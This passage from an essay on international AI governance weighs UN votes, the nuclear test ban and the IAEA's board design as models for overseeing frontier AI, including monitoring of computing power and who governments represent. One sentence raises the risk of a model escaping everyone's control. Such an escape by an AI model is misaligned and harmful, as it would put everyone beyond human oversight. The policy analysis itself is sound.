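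The General Assembly can act without unanimity by voting, as it did on the Panel. But its resolutions do not generally bind states, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the Assembly voted 191 to 2 for a limit on frontier models, with the United States and China opposed, the limit would apply to hardly any frontier developers.

A small group can sometimes help the people it leaves out. The Marshall Islanders' petition to the UN had not stopped nuclear tests in their islands. In 1963, after years of protest around the world, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty that ended their countries' tests above ground. More than 100 other states later joined, but France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere.

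That treaty helped outsiders partly because fallout also landed on Americans and Russians. The US–China talks may likewise help protect outsiders from a model that escapes everyone's control, since that would endanger everyone. They are less likely to help when interests differ. Neither government has much reason to work on safeguards in Amharic or on poorer countries' access to the best models, and both might accept an arrangement that kept everyone else dependent on their companies.

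### The atomic agency's board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, compromises between these two extremes. About 180 states belong to it, but a board of 35 makes most of the important decisions. Each year the outgoing board gives seats to the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no state among those ten, the board adds that region's most advanced state. These steps normally fill 13 seats. All member states elect the other 22 board members for two-year terms, with seats reserved for regions.

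The states with the most expertise are therefore always present but cannot outvote the other members. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, Canada and South Africa, regularly sit among the 13. No member has a veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran's nuclear programme to the UN Security Council. Iran kept enriching uranium, so referral to a stronger body did not guarantee compliance.

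The first ten seats on a similar board for AI would be hard to fill. The United States and China would qualify, but the rest of the world has 10% of the computing power, and any ranking of the next eight countries would be open to dispute. The selection could also consider control of the supply chain, which would favor the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But most of those chips come from Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN.

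The agency's inspectors also have advantages that inspectors of AI would lack. They can measure a country's uranium and plutonium and compare the amounts with its records, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them onto a disk. Large clusters of chips are easier to count, and few companies make the chips, so computing power is the most promising thing for an AI agency to monitor, although monitoring it would reveal little about what a model could do.

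The bargain behind the inspections would be harder to reproduce. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to accept inspectors in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers accepted no such duty, though they voluntarily admit inspectors to some civilian plants. With AI, the leading states most need inspecting, so an agency that copied the nuclear treaty would inspect the wrong countries. It would also need access to private companies, which produced 91% of last year's notable models, and this would require laws in the United States and China.

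Finally, the United States wanted the atomic agency to exist. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and the Soviet Union came to share his interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. An American government that votes against a panel of scientists is unlikely to propose inspectors for AI. That could change after a disaster, and a board with reserved seats would then be a better starting point than a vote by 193 states or a private deal between two of them.

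### Whom do governments speak for?

All these arrangements give seats to governments, but the principle that everyone affected should have a say is about people. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. If a UN body gave those governments more influence over AI, many of these people would be represented by a government they had not chosen and could not remove. Some of those governments might mainly want better tools for monitoring their own citizens.

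The American objection to authoritarian influence is therefore serious. It seems inconsistent with holding talks with only the Chinese government, though Washington could reply that talking to Beijing gives Beijing no vote over American companies. The objection also applies more to some decisions than others. A dictator and his country's hospital patients both want to prevent a foreign company's agents from shutting down the hospitals, so he may represent the patients adequately in negotiations about cyberattacks, but he is a terrible representative of citizens in negotiations about surveillance or censorship. In the February debate, China urged the Panel to make helping countries build their own AI capacity a "core issue". Citizens may well benefit from that too, but it places no conditions on how governments use AI on them.

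People can take part in international discussions without being represented by their governments. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on the climate chose 100 people from around the world by lot and had them deliberate online for several weeks. The group presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, where it had no formal power. The Global Dialogue could invite a similar group to New York in 2027, because its founding resolution opens it to "all relevant stakeholders" as well as governments. Autocratic governments might prevent their citizens from taking part or punish them for what they said, so the organisers would have to protect participants' identities. Neither the group nor any government could use the Dialogue to bind a developer.
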